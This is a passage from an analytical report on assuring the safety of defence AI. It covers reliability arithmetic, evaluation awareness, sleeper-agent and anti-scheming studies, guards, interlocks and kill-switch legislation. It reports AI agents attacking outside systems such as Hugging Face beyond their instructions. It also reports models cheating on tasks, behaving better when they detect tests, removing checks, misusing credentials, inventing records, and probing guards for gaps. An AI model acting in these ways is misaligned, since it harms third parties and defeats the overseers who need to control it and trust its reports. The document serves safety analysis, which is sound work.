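METR's findings also have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They relied on AI agents to analyse the text because there was far too much for people to read. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that their analysis was misleading. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence on training comes from OpenAI.

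In late July, shortly before it agreed to carry out this inquiry, METR called on companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, The Decoder reported. In October, AISI published its own inquiry into why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project. The report's title refers to "alignment failures".

### From test networks to defence networks

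These tests were run with the safeguards removed, so defence officials could reasonably question whether the results apply to the systems they use. OpenAI ran a new version of the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses for customers, and in preliminary experiments the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for a supply office that uses a commercial product as sold, but less so for military cyber operations. The filters that companies disable for these tests block attacks on computer networks, and a unit whose job is to attack networks would want them disabled too. The Pentagon has also pressed AI companies to drop restrictions on lawful uses.

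Armed forces trust isolation more than any other protection. Many classified networks are physically separated from the internet, which is much stronger protection than the arrangement at OpenAI, where the agents had no direct connection but shared a service that did. No agent in these incidents crossed a true air gap. But defence networks have shared services too, such as software updates, maps and supply databases, and agents may use these to reach one another even if they cannot reach the outside world. An agent could also do great harm without leaving a battle-management network, because such a network holds things more dangerous than anything at Hugging Face.

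Secrecy excludes some of the people who limited the damage in 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published the news, and an unpaid or overworked maintainer may be the only safeguard against a malicious contribution to a public project. On a classified network, fewer people would see the agents' activity, and outsiders such as METR would need clearance to investigate it. However, an armed force can assign officers to watch a small number of agents closely, which OpenAI did not do with tens of thousands. It is doubtful that the force would keep doing so after a year without trouble, because people who monitor reliable machines tend to trust them too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

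A foreign victim might respond before it received an explanation. Suppose a military agent, stuck on an exercise, broke into a rival's command network to look for help. The rival would see a skilled intrusion from an enemy's computers and would have good reason to think it was deliberate. If the agent's operators took nine days to discover what it had done, as OpenAI did, they would deny the attack in good faith during that time, unaware that their own agent was responsible.

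War also produces many impossible tasks. Jamming cuts off data, equipment breaks, and commanders give orders that nobody can carry out in the time allowed. Rules make other tasks impossible. If an enemy headquarters is under a hospital that the rules of engagement protect, the right response to an order to destroy the headquarters may be to report that the order cannot be carried out. An agent trained to finish whatever it starts could treat the rule as one more obstacle. Eurasia Review therefore recommends tests in which a system can complete its task only by exceeding its permission. Any system that completes the task would fail the test.

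The behaviour may also appear only after a system enters service. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic observed the model's most concerning behaviour in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review that was too short to examine long-running work. The institute concludes that control should depend mainly on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Armed forces can do all three in peacetime, but a commander in battle will be reluctant to suspend an agent's authority while somebody reviews its records.

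None of the published accounts describes an agent that defied a direct human order to stop. When AISI and OpenAI ended runs, the agents stopped, which is a better result than Palisade's experiment might suggest. The failures came earlier, when agents knowingly went beyond their instructions and people did not notice or did not understand what they saw. Better monitoring would therefore help most in defence systems that give people hours to respond.

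## What testing can show about a defence AI

A long run of trials without an accident gives armed forces a reason to rely on a system whose inner workings nobody fully understands. If that record is the only reason to expect no unauthorised harm, the system is merely tested to be benign. Statisticians can calculate how strongly such a record supports that expectation if the trials resemble real use and the system behaves the same way outside them, but both conditions are doubtful in defence.

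### The arithmetic of a perfect record

Suppose that an air-defence system has a fixed chance p of firing on a harmless aircraft each time it receives an alert. The chance that it gets through n independent alerts without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. Testers cannot observe p, but they can ask how high it could be before a perfect record would be surprising. By convention, they draw the line at a 5 per cent chance:

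(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the system handles 50,000 simulated alerts without a mistake, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it makes no more than 6 mistakes per 100,000 alerts. A system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a mistake.

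Six in 100,000 sounds very safe. But if the system then receives 100 alerts a year for 30 years, the chance of at least one mistake at that rate is

1 − (1 − 0.00006)^3,000 ≈ 16 per cent.

This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because a flawless system would have produced the same trial results. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about nine million alerts without a mistake. A single mistake would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

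Aircraft engineers found decades ago that testing alone could not practically show that a critical system was reliable enough. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025) that a catastrophic failure should be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole service life of all aircraft of a given type, or about one failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and listed the arming of nuclear warheads among the uses that worried them.

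Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the common faults show up early and the rest are rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures from tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the system's estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

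Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run for T hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without one and a 9 per cent chance of doing so for the next 10,000. Greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

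For an airliner, confidence beyond what testing alone can support comes from understanding the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers have examined a system and are 95 per cent sure that it has no faults, they can reasonably expect about ten times as many failure-free hours in service as they saw in testing. They can run a few copies for a year, then use that year's record to justify the next. This method doesn't work for AI, because nobody understands a trained model well enough to be 95 per cent sure that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby call a failure rate of one in 1,000 weak assurance and one in a million modest, and they suggest one in a trillion for dangers to humanity's existence. An air-defence system with 50,000 perfect trials falls between weak and modest.

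### Rare alerts and fast simulation

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which matters for defence. If a system seldom has to act and testers can run through its decisions quickly, they can fit centuries of service into a short trial. For a program that receives one input a month and handles it in a tenth of a second, testers could show in about 16 days that it meets an aircraft-like standard.

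Early warning and missile defence resemble this case in that real attacks are rare. Nine million simulated alerts at a tenth of a second each would take ten and a half days. An AI agent that needed ten minutes for each scenario would take 171 years, but 1,000 copies could do the work in about two months. The number of trials is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was in the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini made the same observation in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper. They denied ever setting a fixed limit on what testing could establish, and wrote that cheap computing had shifted the doubt to the simulation and to the method of judging whether each answer was right.

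It can be harder to tell whether a targeting system's answer is right than whether an autopilot's is. If a simulator labels a building as a barracks because an old database does, but the building is now a school, the simulator will count a strike on it as a success, and running the same trial nine million times would not reveal the mistake.

### Trials that do not resemble the next war

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Nobody can draw such a sample from a future war, whereas an airline can record thousands of ordinary flights.

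The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose that the 50,000 simulated alerts are variations on 200 scenarios, and that whether the system makes a mistake depends almost entirely on the scenario. The testers then effectively have 200 independent trials, and their upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, which is 250 times the limit they thought they had established.

Situations missing from the trials can make the estimate even less accurate. If 1 per cent of wartime alerts involve a situation the designers never imagined, and the system gets half of those wrong, these errors alone give it an error rate of 0.5 per cent. This is about 80 times the limit of 6 in 100,000, but the trials would not reveal it. The sunlight that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 was a situation of this kind.

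A system's average error rate is a poor guide to danger when an enemy is looking for the cases in which it does badly. Suppose a particular pattern of radar reflections makes an air-defence system fire, and occurs by chance once in ten million alerts. Ordinary trials will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovers it can produce it repeatedly. Red-teaming is a better guide because the testers also search for weaknesses. But even if a team finds none in a month, a hostile state with several years and perhaps a stolen copy of the model may still find one.

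The system also changes, because AI companies release new models every few months and an armed force will not want to fight with an old one. If the air-defence system gets an update every month, each version handles only about eight real alerts. Earlier versions' records are relevant only if the update did not change the behaviour in question. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, so engineers must run the repaired version for a long time before they trust it as much as the old one. Retraining a model may alter billions of numbers at once, which makes it harder to say what stayed the same.

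### A system that recognises the test

More realistic scenarios would reduce these problems. They may not help if a system can tell when it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behaves better then than in real use. It could do so without intending to deceive anyone, if training taught it to be careful in situations that look like the ones in which people graded it.

Suppose a defence ministry is choosing from many candidate systems, of which 79 per cent are benign, 20 per cent are openly faulty and 1 per cent are harmful only outside tests. Each openly faulty system has a 1 per cent chance of passing the tests, and the others always pass.

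| Kind of system | Share before testing | Chance of passing | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 79% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Openly faulty | 20% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Harmful only outside tests | 1% | 100% | 1.25% |

The last figure in the table comes from dividing the systems that are harmful only outside tests by all the systems that pass:

0.01 / (0.79 + 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.25 per cent.

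Testing has cut the ministry's chance of picking a bad system from 21 per cent to 1.5 per cent. But systems that are harmful only outside tests are slightly more common among those that passed than they were before testing, and they make up five-sixths of the remaining bad systems. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce their share of the passing systems, which would still be 1.25 per cent if every openly faulty system had failed.

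The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the assumption that these systems always pass is a strong one. If such a system instead mistook one trial in 1,000 for real use and misbehaved, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials, and such systems would make up about 0.06 per cent of those that pass. Running many realistic trials therefore protects well against a system that recognises most tests but not all.

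Military exercises are easy to recognise. Armed forces commonly label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and a model can read those labels. Removing the labels would make a test more informative but could cause another false alarm like NORAD's in 1979. A real war would also bring months of news, failing communications and casualty reports, which testers would have to fake convincingly.

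### Evidence from language models

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, called "sleeper agents", to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then pursue a harmful aim. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could survive standard safety training, and training designed to expose it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better. The 2024 study showed that a harmful model could pass through training and tests undetected. It did not show that such models arise by accident, because the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately.

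Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes work with OpenAI on models with no planted trigger. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging its work. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the share of samples in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2.3 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Further experiments showed that such reasoning itself made o3 less likely to act covertly.

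Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because o3 suspected it was being tested. But o3 wrote down this suspicion too rarely for it to explain most of the improvement. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every sample that mentioned a test, the rate would still have fallen to about 5 per cent. Suspicion that o3 did not write down could account for more. At the time, the models also often misidentified a test's purpose, and Apollo Research did not think they were capable of the most worrying forms of deception.

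In a separate training run meant only to improve a model's abilities, the share of samples that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0 per cent to 20.6 per cent. If ordinary capability training has this effect, developers cannot avoid it just by leaving out safety training, and more capable models will probably be harder to test.

The system cards of 2026, in which developers describe a new model and its test results, also report signs that models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment but noted "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, that model said significantly more often than earlier ones that it was being tested. Anthropic called the rate of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 significant and added that the model did not always say when it was aware.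 Testers who rely on a model's written reasoning will therefore undercount how often it recognises a test.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the newer Mythos 5.2. Using tools that examine a model's internal workings, Anthropic judged that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 per cent. Cheema's complaint is that the card says almost nothing about how the choices changed. That is a serious gap, because a buyer needs to know whether the model would behave worse in service, and by how much.

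*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's models cheated on a task that tempted them to do so. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The research took a couple of days, the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, a tester who announced the test to Fable 5.2 would see only about a fifth of the cheating that occurs without the announcement.

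Test results can also make a model look worse than it is. In a study from November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick.

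The same confusion would be dangerous in a command system. Enemies send false orders, so designers will train an AI to distrust suspicious ones. During an exercise or a real battle, the AI might mistake a genuine ceasefire order for a test of its resistance to deception, and keep firing.

Models can also mistake real work for a test. In 5 to 24 per cent of the real cases in the OpenAI study, depending on the model, they wrote that they were being evaluated. A weapon system that mistook a war for an exercise might give too little weight to the people it could harm.

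These percentages are imprecise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use and found that the choice of material can distort the result. Differences in which model wrote the examples of ordinary use explained 11 per cent of the variation in the measurements and could change the ranking of the models tested. A question that revealed one model's suspicion that it was being tested could work no better than chance on another. Comparing one developer's figure with another's is therefore unwise. But the basic ability is widespread. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it is not unique to models trained in America.

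### The case for testing

Despite these limits, testing is very good at finding ordinary faults, and those are the faults that have killed people in automated defence so far. A trial with friendly aircraft that had lost their identification signals might have exposed the Patriot's overly broad rule for recognising missiles before it led to the deaths of a Tornado's crew. In the ministry's example, testing removed 99 per cent of the openly faulty systems, but it would be a mistake to treat the remaining systems as equally safe against every danger.

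In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, defends measuring software reliability. British safety practice requires engineers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Ashmore shows that they can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and argues that if they merely follow a standard where measurement is possible, they may miss chances to reduce risk. Measuring reliability where possible is also good advice for an AI system with a narrow job and a stable environment, such as one that predicts when aircraft parts will fail.

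The alternatives to testing are also fallible. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that costly analyses used to show that accidents are extremely unlikely "are so often wrong". Trials can reveal that an analysis has left something out, or that a proof or safety interlock rests on a false assumption about the battlefield.

Testers can reduce evaluation awareness by using material from real work. OpenAI replays anonymised conversations, though Infobae reports that a model may still notice that it is being tested if the simulated replies from its software tools are inconsistent. OpenAI also uses other AI agents, with a lot of computing power, to search for failures. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records. An armed force could build tests from its own logs,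 but it has far more logs from peacetime than from war.

A model's internal activity can also provide evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it. Researchers could suppress the signal and check whether a model then behaves worse, which they could not learn just by watching it pass tests.

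Inspecting a system's internal activity can provide evidence that further trials cannot. Suppose an inspection catches 80 per cent of the systems that are harmful only outside tests and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the others. The share of such harmful systems among the ministry's remaining candidates would fall from 1.25 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. However, it is hard to know how well the inspection works, because researchers can check it on sleeper agents they made themselves, but a model that acquired the same behaviour by accident might have different internal activity.

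Monitoring a system in service adds evidence from real use. Bishop writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can put an upper limit on dangerous failures, but not one low enough for systems such as an aircraft's controls. He built a statistical model of a fleet whose operators find and repair faults as they occur. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, repairs greatly improve long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. This argument depends on surviving the early failures, so it suits a supply agent that misroutes a convoy much better than a warning system whose first serious failure could start a nuclear war.

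Even good evidence does not settle how safe a defence AI has to be. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that it should meet the same kind of risk threshold as other critical systems, and that democratic institutions should set the threshold instead of AI companies. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people exposed. Suppose the air-defence figures applied to a system whose mistakes could each destroy a town. If testing showed only that the system made no more than 6 mistakes per 100,000 alerts, then at 100 alerts a year each resident's yearly risk of death could be as high as 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times Starr's limit.

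Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI systems fail in unpredictable ways that differ from human failures. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, but the comparison still matters. If a ship's crew would shoot down more airliners without the software than with it, rejecting the software would also kill people. Armed forces have long accepted such trade-offs. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy is also harder to make reliable.

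### When passing a test earns more power

What an armed force does with a good record also affects the danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not save her, but it will let her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her makes her injuries worse. The three philosophers apply this to AI in four premises:

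1. A serious safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful an AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures will make the AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe. They discuss safety measures in general, but their reasoning closely fits testing in defence. An AI that handles supplies well for a year may be allowed to suggest targets, and one that suggests good targets may be allowed to assign them. Some writers on defence already recommend that commanders build trust in AI agents by watching them perform.

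Suppose an AI serves for up to five years and its commanders withdraw it after its first failure. A failure in the first year would kill 10 people. After each year without a failure, the commanders give the AI ten times as much authority, so a failure in the fifth year would kill 100,000.

| Yearly chance of failure | Expected deaths if authority grows tenfold each year | Expected deaths if authority stays the same |
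|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,900 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 7,400 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 1,100 | 0.5 |

If the AI's authority grows, cutting its yearly chance of failure from 50 per cent to 10 per cent nearly doubles the expected deaths, because the AI is much more likely to reach a powerful position before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues describe this effect. But cutting the chance to 1 per cent brings expected deaths well below their level at 50 per cent, because the AI will probably retire without failing.

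Cappelen and colleagues use the term "optimists" for people who put their hope in such improvements. They reply that safety has to keep up with AI's growing power, but every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They compare achieving perfect safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas doing damage takes no precision. They could add that another AI will replace this one when it is retired, so the growth in power never really ends. Their reply is persuasive over an unlimited period, but imperfect safety can still be worth having over the life of one weapon system.

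A different reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. This underrates how much engineers learn from accidents. Aviation became safer largely because investigators found the causes of crashes and regulators required repairs. A failed test is better than an accident because engineers can learn the same lesson while the AI still controls little. Chalk is therefore a poor comparison for a test that exposes a fault, though it is a good one for a test that serves mainly to justify giving the AI more control.

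For defence AI, the best reply is that success need not bring more power. The last column of the table shows that if authority stays the same, every improvement in reliability saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept a similar point when they exempt sterilised surgical instruments and locked doors from their argument, because neither makes the thing it guards against more powerful. They also concede that handholds on the rock face, which prevent some falls and break others, could be a good idea. A fixed limit on the weapons and networks an AI can reach would work similarly.

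Commanders will find such a limit hard to keep during a war, when a system with a perfect record could take over work from exhausted staff. Bloomfield and Rushby's method for aircraft also extends trust a year at a time, but there the record justifies more hours of the same kind of flying, where a failure would have the same consequences. Two years of running supply convoys well is little evidence of how an AI will choose targets. This problem is worst for a system that is harmful only outside tests, because it will pass at every stage and may do no harm until it has enough authority to cause a great deal of it.

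## What design can guarantee about a defence AI

A fixed limit on the weapons and networks an AI can reach protects people even if the AI's good record was misleading. A system is benign by design if the way engineers built it is the reason it cannot, or will not, do unauthorised harm. Engineers can withhold the means to do harm, add a separate mechanism that blocks harmful commands before they reach the weapon, or give the system goals that leave it no reason to harm anyone. A seller who calls a weapon safe by design could mean any of these three protections, which fail in different circumstances.

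### Withholding the means

An AI that can only read a list of spare parts cannot launch a missile, whatever its goals are. Nobody has to understand the model to know this. Computer scientists use the term "least privilege" for the rule that each user or program gets only the access its job requires.

A physical interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds, ideally without relying on software. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shared a software fault with an earlier model, the Therac-20. In the Therac-20, the fault only blew fuses because the machine had independent protective circuits. Patients died after the manufacturer left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

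Nuclear weapons have several interlocks, and one accident came close to defeating them all. In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming steps because the break-up triggered them much as a deliberate drop would have. A safety engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. American designers afterwards added parts that fail in a fire before the heat can defeat the locks on the firing circuit. This protection relies on how materials behave when hot, so engineers do not have to test every possible fire.

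It is harder to withhold the means of harm from an AI that does useful military work. A program that summarises intelligence has no weapon, but it can still mislead a president who has one. Armed forces also seldom know which of an agent's many permissions are dangerous. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest using the system's own mistakes to find out:

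1. Give the system test questions that closely resemble its intended job.
2. Take the questions it answers wrongly, and list the affordances and permissions it would need to carry out each wrong answer.
3. Remove those that a wrong answer needs and the right answer does not.

The paper's example is an AI that handles classified records. Someone has uploaded 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some lines have a classification marking. An analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary. The AI should leave out the unmarked lines, propose markings for them and ask a human to review those proposals. Marking every unmarked line top secret without telling anyone would be wrong because it classifies too much. Marking the lines unclassified or including them unmarked would also be wrong because either could give the analyst top-secret material.

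Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the system might need for the three wrong responses. They remove two of them, the permission to write markings into the notes and the permission to summarise unmarked lines. Without these two, the system cannot carry out any of the wrong responses but can still carry out the right one.

The method takes few resources, and a defence ministry could start using it now. It only finds dangers that the test questions bring out, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that it shares the usual faults of such tests, including evaluation awareness, where the AI recognises that it is being tested. The method also leaves the AI able to read top-secret files and send text to an analyst who is not cleared to see them, because the right response needs both permissions. If the AI misread a marked line, or had some reason to leak it, removing the other two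 permissions would not prevent the leak.

Least privilege can keep a supply agent away from missiles, but it helps least with targeting. An AI needs the same access to recommend a strike on a school as on a barracks, so restricting its access cannot block the mistaken recommendation without also blocking the correct one.

### Safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states have long had to protect an overwhelming force that a few people control. Torges proposes adapting three of their safeguards to automated armies, where one flaw near the top of the command structure could turn much of the force against its own side.

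The first is integrity of command, meaning that the force acts only on genuine orders. American nuclear weapons have coded locks, called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from arming until its crew enters a code. Drones could similarly check a cryptographic signature before obeying an order. This protects well against a hacker who sends false orders from outside, but less well against a misaligned AI in the middle of the chain, because an AI that turns a general's order into instructions for drones must be able to sign those instructions. As one remedy, the general could sign a set of limits, such as an area and an end time, that stay attached to the order. Each drone would then refuse any instruction outside those limits, even one the AI has validly signed.

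Containment limits how much of the force any one point in the network can control. If 20 AI controllers each command 5 per cent of the drones, an attacker who takes over one gets only that 5 per cent. This protection fails if all 20 run the same model, so Torges counts avoiding a single shared vulnerability as part of containment.

Ensuring soundness of command means checking the order itself. An army can require more than one party to commit the force, or let subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality. American missile crews follow a two-person rule, under which one officer alone cannot launch. A second person is much less useful if both have only the same screen to go on. The United States also does not apply the rule to the president, who can order nuclear use alone. This supports Torges's view that commanders will resist checks on their own orders.

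Someone also has to keep checking that these safeguards work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear state hold comprehensive, independent and regular reviews of how accidents or unauthorised use could happen, and extend them to AI. Past reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central and that engineers can adequately test the technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may make all three false. Reviews would also have to be more frequent. A review every five years makes sense for a warhead whose parts seldom change, but it would examine only one of about 60 versions of a model updated every month.

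### Stopping a system that has already started

Stop mechanisms take away a system's means of acting after it has begun to use them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it or shut it down. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

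Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would order a company to act, and the company would carry out the order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Officials could start with a milder measure than a shutdown, such as limiting computing power or disabling one capability. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and officials would then verify this through audits or inspections. Verification is valuable because OpenAI's staff wrongly believed for six days in July that their shutdown was complete.

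The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Incidents that would allow an emergency order include sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The incident must occur outside red-teaming or other structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

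In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears a false baseline of safety, where companies do only the legal minimum. His doubt about speed is reasonable, since the Hugging Face attack lasted only days and the government would first have to establish that an incident had occurred. But a company with a working shutdown mechanism could use it without waiting for an order.

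The bill has no special rule for military systems, and its design does not suit them. It would not cover an AI that an armed force built for its own use, because the force would not be offering it to a third party. A company might be unable to reach a copy of its model on a classified network. Where the bill did apply, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown, but could shut down a model that soldiers were relying on in battle without consulting the Pentagon. The bill does direct the department to consider requiring that companies be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version. An air-defence battery would need such a backup before anyone could safely stop its AI.

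A stop order also works only if the system receives it. A designer can avoid this problem by making the system's authority to act expire unless someone keeps renewing it. If a drone's authority lasts ten minutes, the drone will stop within ten minutes of losing contact. But an enemy can then disable it by jamming its radio for ten minutes. Halving the interval halves both the longest time the drone can act unsupervised and the time the enemy has to jam it. No choice of interval removes this conflict between Hays's two rules for nuclear weapons, that a weapon must always work when ordered and never otherwise.

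### A guard in front of the weapon

Instead of withholding a weapon altogether, engineers can let an AI propose commands and have a separate guard check each one. The potential gain is large. If one in 1,000 of the AI's commands is unsafe and the guard misses one unsafe command in 10,000, the chance that a command is both unsafe and gets through is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

At 1,000 commands a day, one unsafe command would get through about every 27 years.

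This calculation is correct only if the guard's errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI and the guard use the same outdated map, and the map causes one in 100 of the AI's unsafe commands, the guard will miss all of those. One unsafe command would then get through about every 100 days.

If the AI looks for gaps in the guard, its failures and the guard's are no longer independent. If each new version of a blocked command has a one in 10,000 chance of getting through, the AI has an even chance of success after about 6,900 attempts, which software might make in minutes. Once it finds a gap, it can use it every time, and the guard stops none of those commands. If one command in 1,000 is unsafe, one then gets through every day. A partial remedy is to suspend the AI after, say, three blocked commands and call an officer. The AI then has only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting a command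 through before a person looks, but an intelligent system might study the rules and find a gap without testing any commands.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guard meant to withstand an AI that wants a catastrophe, has unlimited intelligence and knows the system's full design. The AI runs on one device and the machinery it controls is on another. Each command has to pass through a small program that checks it against written rules. If a command breaks a rule, the program either replaces it with a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing, or returns an error so that the AI can try again.

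Cryptography protects the guard from tampering. People sign the program and its rules on separate terminals that stay offline and are switched on only for signing. A security chip at the machinery's controller allows only correctly signed software to run. An AI trying to forge a signature by guessing a 256-bit key would need about 6 × 10^47 years, even with one 128-core processor for every person on Earth. Intelligence would not speed up the guessing, but it could help the AI find a faster method, and mathematicians have not proved that none exists.

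Wang and colleagues present a working prototype and a formal proof that the scheme is secure. The proof relies on three assumptions: the AI and the machinery are on separate devices, the AI attacks only through software and networks, and people can write rules that would prevent disaster if fully enforced. People can update the rules the guard enforces, so the rules don't have to be perfect or permanent.

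The assumption about rules is the hardest to meet in war. A simple program can enforce "do not fire outside this area" by comparing coordinates, but it cannot enforce "do not fire on civilians" unless something else identifies civilians for it, and the AI may be wrong about who is a civilian. Doing nothing is not always safe either, because if the guard stops a battery from intercepting a missile, the missile may land on a town. An AI that briefs a president sends no commands to machines, so the guard has nothing to check.

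Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. For a missile battery, the world model might predict where debris falls, and the specification might allow at most a one in a million chance that debris hits a town.

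A proof covers every situation in the world model, including ones that no tester would think to try. It also holds even if the AI can recognise a test, because it does not depend on observing the AI's behaviour.

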